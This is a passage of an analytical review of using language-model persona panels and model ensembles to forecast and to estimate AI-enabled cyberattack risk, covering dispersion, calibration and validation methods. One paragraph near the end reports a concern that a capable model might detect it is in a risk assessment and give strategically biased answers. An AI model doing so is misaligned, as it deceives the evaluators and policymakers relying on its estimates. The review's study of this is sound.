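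Among the newer models that Aitchison and colleagues combined into teams, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts very close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best team lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, because other models in the pool could provide nearly the same forecasts. Removing Grok 4, whose forecasts were more distinctive, lowered the score by about 1.7 points. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

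Aitchison and colleagues averaged the distance between two models over all the questions, so their result is evidence about which models to combine, but it can't show whether a team is less accurate on the questions where its members disagree. The same is true of *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studied 70 LLM forecasters on ForecastBench questions. In 11 of 16 comparisons, it found a pair of weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest single one. Adding more models to a pair didn't consistently improve it.

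Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and others in which more accurate LLM forecasters produced forecasts that correlated more with those of human crowds. If that continues, forecasts from different companies' models may converge as the models improve. Some of that convergence would reflect better forecasting, which would make agreement more reassuring. But some might reflect reliance on the same human opinions, which would not, and the dispersion would look the same in either case.

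Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, come closer to asking whether models from different providers disagree more on difficult cases. They had seven models, each from a different provider, score the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with analysts. The models scored each session on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models generally giving higher scores than others, and 32% came from disagreements specific to particular calls.

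Boustanifar and Mansouri found that dispersion among the models did not predict how far apart analysts' next forecasts were, how wrong those forecasts were, the gap between buying and selling prices for the shares, trading volume, or the variance of returns. They tested these measures because a call ambiguous enough to make the models disagree should give people trouble too.

This added-value test was demanding because it controlled for analysts' earlier disagreement, company size and several other facts known without the models. Dispersion might have passed a plain ranking test. Boustanifar and Mansouri also averaged the dispersion over all 13 measures, which could have diluted a signal from one or two of them. Scoring a text is a different task from forecasting, and only one of the five outcomes was a forecast error. That error was the analysts', not the models'.

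Models can disagree even about something unambiguous, as one of the 13 measures shows. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked for the share of words in each session that were specific, such as names, dates and sums of money, and told the models how to calculate it. The models' rankings of the calls agreed less on this than on any other measure, with an average correlation of 0.23. Much of the disagreement arose because the models miscounted the words, with totals ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the correct word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47.

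## What have persona panels shown when asked about AI risk?

Most AI risk estimates, unlike share price forecasts, can't be checked against outcomes, so two projects that used persona panels to estimate AI risk evaluated the panels in other ways. In December 2025 SaferAI published a comparison of its five simulated experts with nine human experts. Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts, and tested the panels on related quantities with known values.

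### How five personas become one risk estimate

Each of SaferAI's nine models calculates the expected annual damage from one kind of attack. Murray and colleagues split this damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when one does. They first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using published data where they could find any. An expert reviewed these baseline values, which appear in the prompts.

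They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. The model of ransomware against smaller companies has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary that SaferAI posted on the forum LessWrong, doing this with human experts takes eight weeks and costs $10,000 per model.

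For each estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives an expert persona and the baseline value, then follows a fixed series of steps. It breaks down the benchmark task that defines the AI's ability, judges how hard the parts are, makes a first estimate, considers what its range would imply, and gives its final numbers. In early experiments, a second round of estimates didn't significantly change their quality, so the researchers kept one round. A cybersecurity expert then checked the results for implausible values.

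Next, the researchers fit a distribution to each persona's best guess and range. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. For counts and sums of money they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$, with mean

$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

The last step pools the personas as described earlier. For each draw, the simulation picks one persona at random, samples a value for every factor from that persona's distributions, and multiplies the values. The spread of the resulting damage figures is the reported uncertainty.

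As in any pooled forecast, the reported range of uncertainty is widened both by disagreement between the personas and by the range each persona gives. The final distribution doesn't show how much of its width comes from each source.

The stated ranges also affect the headline estimate. In two of the nine models, expected damage fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the reasons Claude gave, such as that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. In an invented example, the baseline has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 200, which gives a mean of 48. A persona then answers 15, 25 and 40 for attackers with AI, which gives a mean of 26. The most likely value rises by a quarter, but the mean falls by almost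 half because the persona left out the high values.

### Small differences in a product of factors

Underestimating the spread of each factor matters more when a model multiplies several of them. Suppose that four factors are independent and that the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.2, which means that a typical value is about 20% too high or too low. The logarithms add up, so their variances do too, and the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4}\times0.2=0.4$. In a normal distribution, the 95th and 5th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so the ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the damage is

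$$e^{2\times1.645\times0.4}\approx3.7.$$

If each factor has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is 1.0 and the ratio is about 27. A panel with a standard deviation of 0.2 per factor, when 0.5 would be right, therefore narrows the range from 27-fold to less than fourfold.

SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors in a draw from the same persona, so they aren't fully independent. A persona that gives low estimates for every factor contributes several low values to the same product. In the extreme case where all four factors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add up to 0.8 and 2.0.

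| Standard deviation of each factor's logarithm | Ratio if factors are independent | Ratio if factors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 720 |

Within one persona's distributions, the simulation still draws each factor independently. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling, think independence is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs, and someone would have to estimate how strongly the two parameters in each pair are related.

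### The simulated experts and the human ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its human panel, and nine agreed to take part. Both panels estimated only one model in common, a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

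Such differences compound because the model multiplies attackers, attempts and damage. If each were 55% lower, the total would be about eleven times lower. The human panel expected much larger increases in damage from AI than the simulated panel did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans are right, the simulated forecasters share an error that can't be detected from the spread of their forecasts.

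The simulated experts also varied less than the humans, as measured by the coefficient of variation. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may genuinely have agreed, or that the personas may have been less diverse than the human experts. The second explanation would fit the narrow spread of the simulated ECB panel.

The gap is probably also understated, because the human experts discussed their estimates between rounds, which tends to narrow disagreement, while the personas answered only once.

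Disagreement among humans doesn't reflect only uncertainty either. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The humans disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1.

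Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts stated wider ranges when their estimates were further from their group's mean. The rank correlation between range width and distance from the mean, calculated separately for each human expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The relationship was less consistent among the simulated experts, so an unusual estimate from a persona was a less reliable sign that the model's stated uncertainty was high.

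The tails of the two panels' damage distributions also differed. To compare their shapes, the researchers subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the interquartile range. The human panel's tails became heavier as the AI became more capable, meaning the humans allowed more for extreme outcomes. This makes sense because nobody had yet seen an AI that could solve every benchmark task. The simulated panel's tails followed no clear pattern and were lightest for the best AI of the time. Before this rescaling, the simulated experts' distributions did widen with AI ability in almost all nine models.

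Some of the simulated estimates of risk were lower for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because the prompt specifies that the AI can solve every task up to the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have responded to how relevant the task was, or that their difficulty ranking may be wrong. Sampling noise is another possible cause, since each persona gave only one answer per question.

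### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid each of 73 results in turn, gave a panel of five personas the remaining results and descriptions of the agents, and asked them to estimate the hidden result.

The average of the five answers was accurate. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, its average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. The correlation between estimates and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.98. Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy, because errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked the models to recall results on the oldest benchmark without showing them the other agents.

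The personas' stated ranges did worse, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. If errors are normally distributed around the best guess, a range that contains the truth 39% of the time must be about 3.2 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. This is a concern for any method that turns stated ranges into reported uncertainty, as SaferAI's does, although SaferAI used a different Claude model and asked a different kind of question.

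These tests are also easier than estimating a factor in a risk model, because the prompt contains results for similar agents. On one benchmark, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the prompt. Many AI risk questions similarly ask about an AI more capable than any that exists.

Lorenz and Fritz could have ranked the 73 figures by the spread of the five answers and checked whether a wider spread went with a larger error in the average answer. They report accuracy, calibration and how often the ranges contained the true value, but not this comparison.

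### Three expert studies repeated with personas

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. The first was SaferAI's pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed at one step of an attack if it had an AI that could solve a certain benchmark task. They started from a 25% chance without AI and considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI available at the time and 40–65% for an AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

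The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the first group. GPT-5.1's was only 5.0 points from it, so its estimates must have been at least $16.6-5.0=11.6$ points from the second group's on average. Only seven experts answered every question, so the groups were very small, and the gap between them is a rough indication of how much a human benchmark can depend on which experts take part.

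The second study was SaferAI's ransomware model with its nine human experts. Both panels were close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. These are the average first-round estimates for the least and most capable AI in the study:

| Quantity | Baseline in prompt | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, least capable AI | 10 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Criminal groups, most capable AI | 10 | 27 | 176 | 52 |
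| Attempts per group, least capable AI | 200 | 218 | 220 | 354 |
| Attempts per group, most capable AI | 200 | 312 | 970 | 524 |

For the most capable AI, multiplying the number of groups by the attempts per group gives about 8,400 attempts a year with GPT-5.1's averages and 171,000 with Opus 4.1's, a 20-fold difference. Both models gave similar reasons, such as limits set by law enforcement and a saturated market. Their written explanations don't account for why their estimates of how high those limits are differed.

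The third study, from 2019, was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. It provides a test of the method outside cybersecurity, though the models may have seen the published results in training. Under high warming, both models' medians for 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. By 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

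### Personas, base models and feedback

The ransomware study also found that estimates varied more with the base model than with the persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. The personas then saw a summary of their own panel's answers and revised their estimates. This reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points but left the difference between models at 4.4.

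Feedback works like the herding described earlier for economists. In the same model, a fall in dispersion from 2.4 to 0.5 corresponds to a herding strength $h$ of 0.79. Herding of this kind doesn't change the panel's mean, so it doesn't change the mean's error. But a reader who takes dispersion as uncertainty would conclude that the estimate had become almost five times as certain. The gap between the two models' panels hardly moved because neither panel was given the other's answers.

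Humans also moved closer together after feedback, but less than Opus 4.1's personas. Another measure of the spread within a panel fell after feedback from 0.73 to 0.55 for the humans, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. Even before feedback, GPT-5.1's panel had about a seventh of the human spread and Opus 4.1's about two-thirds, with the same personas and questions.

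It is unclear how much, if any, of the 2.4 points was due to the personas, because Lorenz and Fritz don't appear to have used repeated runs of one persona as a baseline. Their counts of model calls include no extra calls for such runs. The first benchmark test, for example, took 600 calls per model, one for each combination of 30 figures, five personas and four versions of the evidence. The repeat of the pilot took 55 calls: for each of five tasks, five personas answered twice and one call produced the summary in between.

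Sampling noise alone could produce a difference of this size. If repeated answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, two answers differ by an average of $2s/\sqrt{\pi}\approx1.13s$. In the study of simulated CFOs, repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which implies an average difference of about 2.5 points. The models and questions were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests the cyber personas may have had no effect on the spread.

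Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the pilot with five panellists who all had the same "superforecaster" persona. The average estimate differed from that of the varied expert panel by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6-point gap between the two human groups, so the choice of personas had little effect on the average. If their five descriptions were identical, the spread among these panellists would have measured sampling noise and provided the missing baseline. But the comparison covers only the averages, and the spread can change a lot even when the average doesn't.

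### When the personas read the question differently

On one item in the ransomware study, the personas' estimates varied widely because they interpreted the question differently, which had little to do with uncertainty. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted estimates of the average payment among victims who pay when attackers have AI, and the human experts understood this. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is $165,000 (30% of $550,000).

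For the least capable AI, Opus 4.1's personas answered $575,000, $175,000, $180,000, $170,000 and $170,000. The standard deviation was $161,000, compared with $153,000 for GPT-5.1's panel. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to remove the ambiguity, the standard deviations fell to $7,000 and $12,000. The evidence was the same in both versions, so over 90% of the spread had come from the wording.

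The dispersion was still useful here, because it could have alerted an analyst to a problem with the question. Feedback then made the problem harder to notice. After the feedback summary described one expert's estimate as notably higher, the Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question as intended lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. If the other four personas kept their answers, the standard deviation fell from $161,000 to $41,000, and the mean fell from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the intended figure. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently.

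Human experts misread questions too. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues excluded answers from two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that experts who disagree about the total risk must disagree about at least one of the narrower questions behind it. One of SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts might have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions make this easier to notice. The ransom item suggests that even with a narrow question, it is necessary to check whether respondents have the same scenario in mind.

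### Dispersion on long extrapolations

The most encouraging result for persona panels is that their dispersion grew as the questions moved further from the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz found this in all three repeated studies. In the sea-level study, the spread of the human panel and both simulated panels increased with the year and the amount of warming. In contrast, the dispersion of the simulated ECB panel's unemployment forecasts fell at the longer horizon.

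Larger estimates often have a larger spread simply because they are larger, so a relative measure is a fairer check. These are the coefficients of variation of the five first-round answers to the reworded ransom question, calculated from the individual estimates that Lorenz and Fritz published:

| AI ability | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Second | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Third | 4.0% | 10.9% |
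| Fourth | 5.0% | 15.3% |
| Highest | 4.6% | 19.7% |

Relative dispersion rises at every level for Opus 4.1 and at most levels for GPT-5.1, so larger sums don't fully explain the increase. The answers agree closely at the lowest level partly because every prompt contained the figure of $550,000, and all ten answers were within 6% of it. As the AI in the question became more capable, that figure helped less and the personas had to extrapolate.

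The order in which dispersion rose was known in advance, however, because 2300 is further away than 2050 and an AI at the highest level is further from present experience than one at the lowest. To pass the added-value test, dispersion would have to distinguish between questions that are equally far from the evidence. The amount of dispersion also depends on the base model. On the same question about the most capable AI, Opus 4.1's panel was about four times as dispersed as GPT-5.1's. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread within a panel indicates where disagreement is largest but not how large it is.

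### First-round dispersion and differences between base models

Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between base models, rather than by the panel's final spread. Their case for using the first-round spread is strong, because feedback removed most of the differences between personas without adding any outside evidence. In the ransom example, feedback also pushed the one persona with the intended reading towards the rest. An analyst who runs several rounds should therefore keep the first-round answers.

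Differences between base models are worth examining too. They were initially twice as large as the differences between personas, and almost nine times as large after feedback. They also include errors specific to one model, which don't show up in differences within a panel. The gap between models grew as the questions moved further from the evidence. The two models' estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of 1.4 for the least capable AI and 6.5 for the most capable.

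But the models' estimates were sometimes close to each other and far from the human experts'. For the least capable AI, the models estimated 218 and 220 attempts per group, staying close to the baseline of 200, while the human average was 354. Their sea-level medians for 2050 were also nearly the same and about half the human figure. The humans may be wrong in either case, but nobody could have told from the agreement between the two models that informed people saw the matter differently.

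Two models can also disagree because one tends to give higher estimates than the other, as Opus 4.1 tended to do relative to GPT-5.1 on long extrapolations in all three studies. Part of the gap on any one question may therefore reflect the models' general tendencies, and replacing either model could change it. All of these models are about a year old or older, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

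No one has yet compared the first-round spread or the gap between models with errors on AI risk questions. The recommendation to use these signals rests on how they behave, which makes them more plausible measures of uncertainty than the final spread but doesn't establish that estimates are less accurate when either signal is larger.

### Doubts about simulated experts

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were divided about simulated experts. Some worried that the approach was new and had little empirical support. There was also strong interest in finding out whether it could work, because few people know both AI and the relevant field well, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may trust human judgement more than a model's estimates, even when the two are equally accurate.

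Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, since a language model would be estimating the risks of systems like itself. A more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers, perhaps strategically. If every persona run on that model shared the bias, it would be part of the common error and leave the dispersion unchanged. They don't think this rules out simulated experts, but they want such estimates validated and combined with human oversight.

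The critic on LessWrong objected that agreement on narrow questions can hide uncertainty about how to combine the answers. SaferAI's models, for example, assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, and every persona gives estimates for the same model. If attacks became so profitable that companies spent much more on defence, the total could be wrong even if every individual estimate were right.

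The workshop's emerging view was that researchers should build several risk models with different assumptions. Comparing the models where their results diverge can show which assumptions matter most, which can't be learned from five personas answering questions about one model. The same countermeasure might still help most in models with very different damage estimates.

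## How could real uncertainty be told apart from prompt sensitivity?

An ordinary persona panel uses one wording of the question and takes one answer per persona, so nobody can tell how much of the spread in its answers comes from the roles, the wording or chance. Researchers can find out by varying the roles and the wording and repeating each prompt several times. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to do this with generalizability theory, which language testers use to work out how much a score depends on the examiner, the task or the occasion.

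### A crossed experiment

In a crossed experiment, every base model answers every question with every persona and wording, and each combination is run several times. Fifty questions, three base models, five personas, four wordings and three runs per combination require 9,000 calls.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for one question and one base model. Write run $r$ of persona $j$ with wording $w$ as

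$$p_{jwr}=\mu+a_j+b_w+c_{jw}+e_{jwr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the effect of the persona, $b_w$ is the effect of the wording, $c_{jw}$ is any extra effect of that persona and wording together, and $e_{jwr}$ is sampling noise. In this invented example, three personas estimate an attack's chance of success in percent, and each answers every wording twice:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average |
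|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network defender | 23, 27 | 24, 28 | 31, 35 | 28 |
| Malware analyst | 21, 25 | 28, 32 | 35, 39 | 30 |
| Compliance officer | 25, 29 | 32, 36 | 33, 37 | 32 |
| Average | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

The two answers in each cell are 4 points apart, so their variance is $4^2/2=8$. That is the sampling noise.

Next, we estimate the combined effect of persona and wording. The defender's average is 2 points below the overall average of 30, and wording A's is 5 below it, so we would expect $30-2-5=23$ in the first cell. The actual average is 25, a gap of 2. The nine gaps have a variance of 6 (their squares sum to 24, with 4 degrees of freedom). Each cell averages two runs, so noise accounts for $8/2=4$ of this variance, which leaves 2 for the combined effect.

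The persona averages have a variance of 4 and the wording averages have a variance of 25. Each of these averages covers three cells, so $6/3=2$ of its variance comes from the combined effect and noise. Subtracting 2 from both figures completes the table:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 2 | 1.4 points |
| Wording | 23 | 4.8 points |
| Persona and wording together | 2 | 1.4 points |
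| Sampling noise | 8 | 2.8 points |

A panel that used one wording and one run would have an expected variance of $2+2+8=12$, or a standard deviation of 3.5 points. But one persona answering the same prompt repeatedly would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and one persona answering a different wording each time would have 5.7. If forecasts vary no more across personas than they do across rewordings and repeated runs, the variation across personas adds no information, because a researcher could get just as much disagreement without any personas.

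Wording affects the panel mean too. If five such personas each answer the same wording once, the mean has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, almost all of it from the shared wording. Giving each persona a different wording reduces this to 2.6 points with the same number of answers, but the dispersion then reflects both persona and wording.

A second base model might average 42 on the same prompts. The 12-point gap between the models would be larger than the gap between any two personas or wordings in the table, and no analysis of the first model's answers could reveal it. Lorenz and Fritz found a milder version of this pattern, with gaps of 4.8 points between base models and 2.4 between personas.

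Researchers can separate a persona's fixed habits from its reactions to particular questions by asking it many questions. Having many questions also lets them check whether dispersion is repeatable. They can measure twice how much the personas' forecasts differ on each question, using different wordings and separate runs. If the questions with high dispersion in the first measurement have ordinary dispersion in the second, the differences in dispersion between questions are noise.

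Kishore illustrates the method with simulated data in which language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model is 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Once wording and model count as sources of error, the reliability of a single score is only 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore also made the simulated models reward long answers, and neither the variance table nor the comparison with human graders revealed this bias. Like dispersion, a crossed experiment can't detect an error that all the models share.

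It also measures differences between base models poorly when there are only a few. With three models, Kishore estimates the variance between models at 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. A risk project with two or three base models would do better to report each model's average.

### Which wordings count as equivalent?

The result of a rewording test depends on which changes the researcher counts as rewording. Kishore treats a version that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument, and advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. Many of the 38 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested would not count as equivalent, because they told the model how to reason. The average forecasts for those 38 prompts ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%, but that range reflects differences in reasoning method as well as wording.

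Running the same prompt repeatedly can't replace rewording it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model playing the same persona mostly gave the same answer to a survey question on every call. The answers varied more when surface features changed, such as where in the prompt the persona appeared. A researcher who only repeated the prompt would have concluded that there was almost no noise.

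Existing comparisons suggest that personas often change a model's answers more than rewording the prompt does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording a prompt moved a score for simulated study participants by 1.3 to 13.3 points, while changing the design of the participants moved it by 3.2 to 24.4. In the closest of the four cases, rewording moved the score by 2.4 points and changing the design moved it by 3.2, so the effect of rewording was three-quarters as large.

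But a large persona effect doesn't establish that the estimate is uncertain. In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in personality-style ratings and prompt wording for less than 1%. Those personas were told to show a characteristic at different intensities, and the models did so. The crossed experiment can therefore rule out persona dispersion as a signal of uncertainty, but a panel that passes it needs further checks.

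### Personas that should make no difference

Researchers can replace the five expert personas with five that differ only in name or favourite colour, which have no bearing on how often attackers succeed, and measure the dispersion again. If it is as large as before, the experts' professions contributed nothing to it. If the experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points and the colour personas' forecasts have one of 3, the content of the roles may explain the remaining $\sqrt{4^2-3^2}\approx 2.6$ points.

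In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personas with irrelevant details on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks with verifiable answers. The irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They set the temperature to zero, so sampling noise doesn't explain the drop. However, they measured the worst of a group of irrelevant personas, so their results overstate the typical effect.

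A relevant attribute can also change answers it should not affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched a persona between seeking and avoiding risk, and its choice of phone case colour often changed. When the prompt stated that the person had no colour preference, the choice still shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference for one kind of colour reduced this to at most 3.6%.

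Ren and colleagues also found that, in a simulated investment decision, colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. A "risk-averse" compliance officer may likewise differ from the other cyber personas in unintended ways, even if told to be neutral about everything else.

### Questions with known answers

Personas should give the same answer when the model can calculate it. Suppose an attacker makes three independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is $1-0.8^3=48.8\%$, whatever the forecaster's profession or attitude to risk. If the compliance officer persona answers 60% and the network defender persona answers 40%, their roles are distorting the answers. The same distortion probably affects their other estimates, and its size on questions like this is the minimum amount of dispersion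 to discount in those estimates.

If all the personas answer 49%, that is only limited reassurance, because a role that doesn't affect arithmetic can still raise or lower the answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Researchers should choose these questions based on the information available to the model. If a benchmark score was published after the model's training data ends, the researcher knows the score but the model has to forecast it, so disagreement about it would be reasonable.

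### Adding and withholding evidence

If dispersion reflects uncertainty, it should usually fall when the prompt contains more evidence. For example, a panel could estimate an attack's success rate after seeing 2 successes in 10 attempts, or 20 in 100. The observed rate is 20% both times, but its standard error falls from 12.6 percentage points to 4.0. If dispersion stays the same, it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. If every persona copies the 20%, dispersion is zero both times, even though the smaller sample leaves the rate uncertain.

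Lorenz and Fritz tested how accuracy changed with the evidence in the prompt. When they hid the names of the AI agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. When they included the names, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. The average estimates therefore depend on evidence. The same experiment could show whether the five answers also move closer together as evidence is added.

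Dispersion can also fall because the personas keep their forecasts close to any number in the prompt, as they did with the previous survey's median in the simulated ECB panel. A control prompt with an irrelevant number would show how much agreement this produces. Dispersion may also rightly rise when new evidence conflicts with the old, so researchers should write down whether they expect a rise or a fall before they run the test.

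### Comparison with simple predictors

The last check needs resolved questions. Researchers can fit a regression of the form

$$\ln(1+|\text{error}|)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{horizon}+\beta_2\,\text{level}+\beta_3\ln(1+D),$$

where the level is the panel's mean forecast, or its distance from 50% for a probability. If $\beta_3$ is clearly positive, and including $D$ improves predictions of error on later questions, dispersion passes the added-value test. Ramdowar, whose advisors' errors rose with dispersion no faster than those of a no-change forecast, used a regression like this with past volatility among the predictors. On a standardised scale, the coefficient was 0.006 for disagreement and 0.358 for volatility.

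The regression should include the forecast's level because yes-or-no forecasts near 50% tend to have larger errors. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of language models on prediction markets, rates question difficulty solely by how far the market price is from certainty.

### How weather forecasters validate an ensemble

Weather forecasters routinely compare the spread of their ensembles with later errors. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) mentions that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts does this for its operational forecasts.

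The size test compares an ensemble's error with its spread. Over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should equal $(n+1)/n$ times the average variance of the $n$ members. A larger error suggests that the ensemble is too narrow. Dirkson and Buehner warn that a constant bias can also make the error larger than expected, since it adds to the error without affecting the spread, so forecasters should remove it before running the test.

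If $B$ is the average amount by which the ensemble mean is too high, a simple correction subtracts $B$ from every member and then multiplies each member's distance from the mean by

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}-B^2}{\frac{n+1}{n}S^2}}.$$

Suppose panels of five personas forecast benchmark scores with an average variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 100, and their means are 8 points too low on average. Removing the bias leaves a mean squared error of $100-64=36$, so each forecast's distance from its panel's mean should be multiplied by $k=\sqrt{36/4.8}=2.7$. If the bias were ignored, k would be 4.6 and the panels would still be centred 8 points too low on average.

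Even an ensemble whose spread needs no rescaling can make forecasts that are too extreme. Suppose actual scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, while each member's forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 15. If the members' forecasts correlate at 0.8 with each other and 0.783 with the outcome, a large ensemble has an average variance among its members of 45, which matches the mean squared error of its mean forecast. Moving the forecasts about a third of the way towards the long-run average would reduce that error to 23. Dirkson and Buehner show that centres that adjust only the spread can make their forecasts worse while bringing spread and error closer together.

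### Could AI capability questions support the same correction?

Benchmark scores suit this method because they are numerical and resolve within months. If a model's training data end in August 2025, researchers can ask it about scores published since then instead of waiting for new ones, as long as it can't search the web and the prompt doesn't reveal the answers. Every new base model needs its own correction, and using scores that are already published makes one available soon after the model's release.

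The larger obstacle is that the pace of AI progress affects all the questions together. If progress speeds up, forecasts of a hundred different benchmarks will all be too low. The formula for the number of independent forecasters also applies to questions. If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3 across questions, a hundred questions provide as much information about average error as $100/(1+99\times0.3)=3.3$ independent ones. A useful correction would need outcomes from several periods, including some in which the pace of progress changed.

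A correction learned on one set of questions can also make forecasts worse on another. Dai and colleagues fitted two standard corrections to a model's probabilities using past questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Both improved calibration on later questions from those platforms, but on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, they raised the average calibration error from about 10 percentage points to 14 or 15. Their method, which also considers the text of each question, reduced the Kalshi error to 6. A factor for rescaling dispersion would face the same difficulty, although these corrections changed probabilities rather than dispersion.

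Extrapolating from benchmark scores to rare harms is a much larger step than extrapolating from one prediction market to another. Errors in forecasting benchmark scores come mostly from misjudging how fast AI improves, while errors in forecasting cyberattack damage also come from misjudging criminals, defenders and victims, which benchmarks don't measure. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) points out that a match between spread and error over all forecasts doesn't guarantee one within a subset. Rare harms would be a subset with hardly any outcomes to test for a match.

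Collecting outcomes for the harms themselves would take too long. If a thousand independent events each have a forecast probability of 0.1%, and the forecasts are right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the true probability is three times as high, that chance is still 5%. A thousand resolved questions with no harmful event would be only moderate evidence that the forecasts weren't three times too low.

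### Measuring uncertainty by changing the prompt

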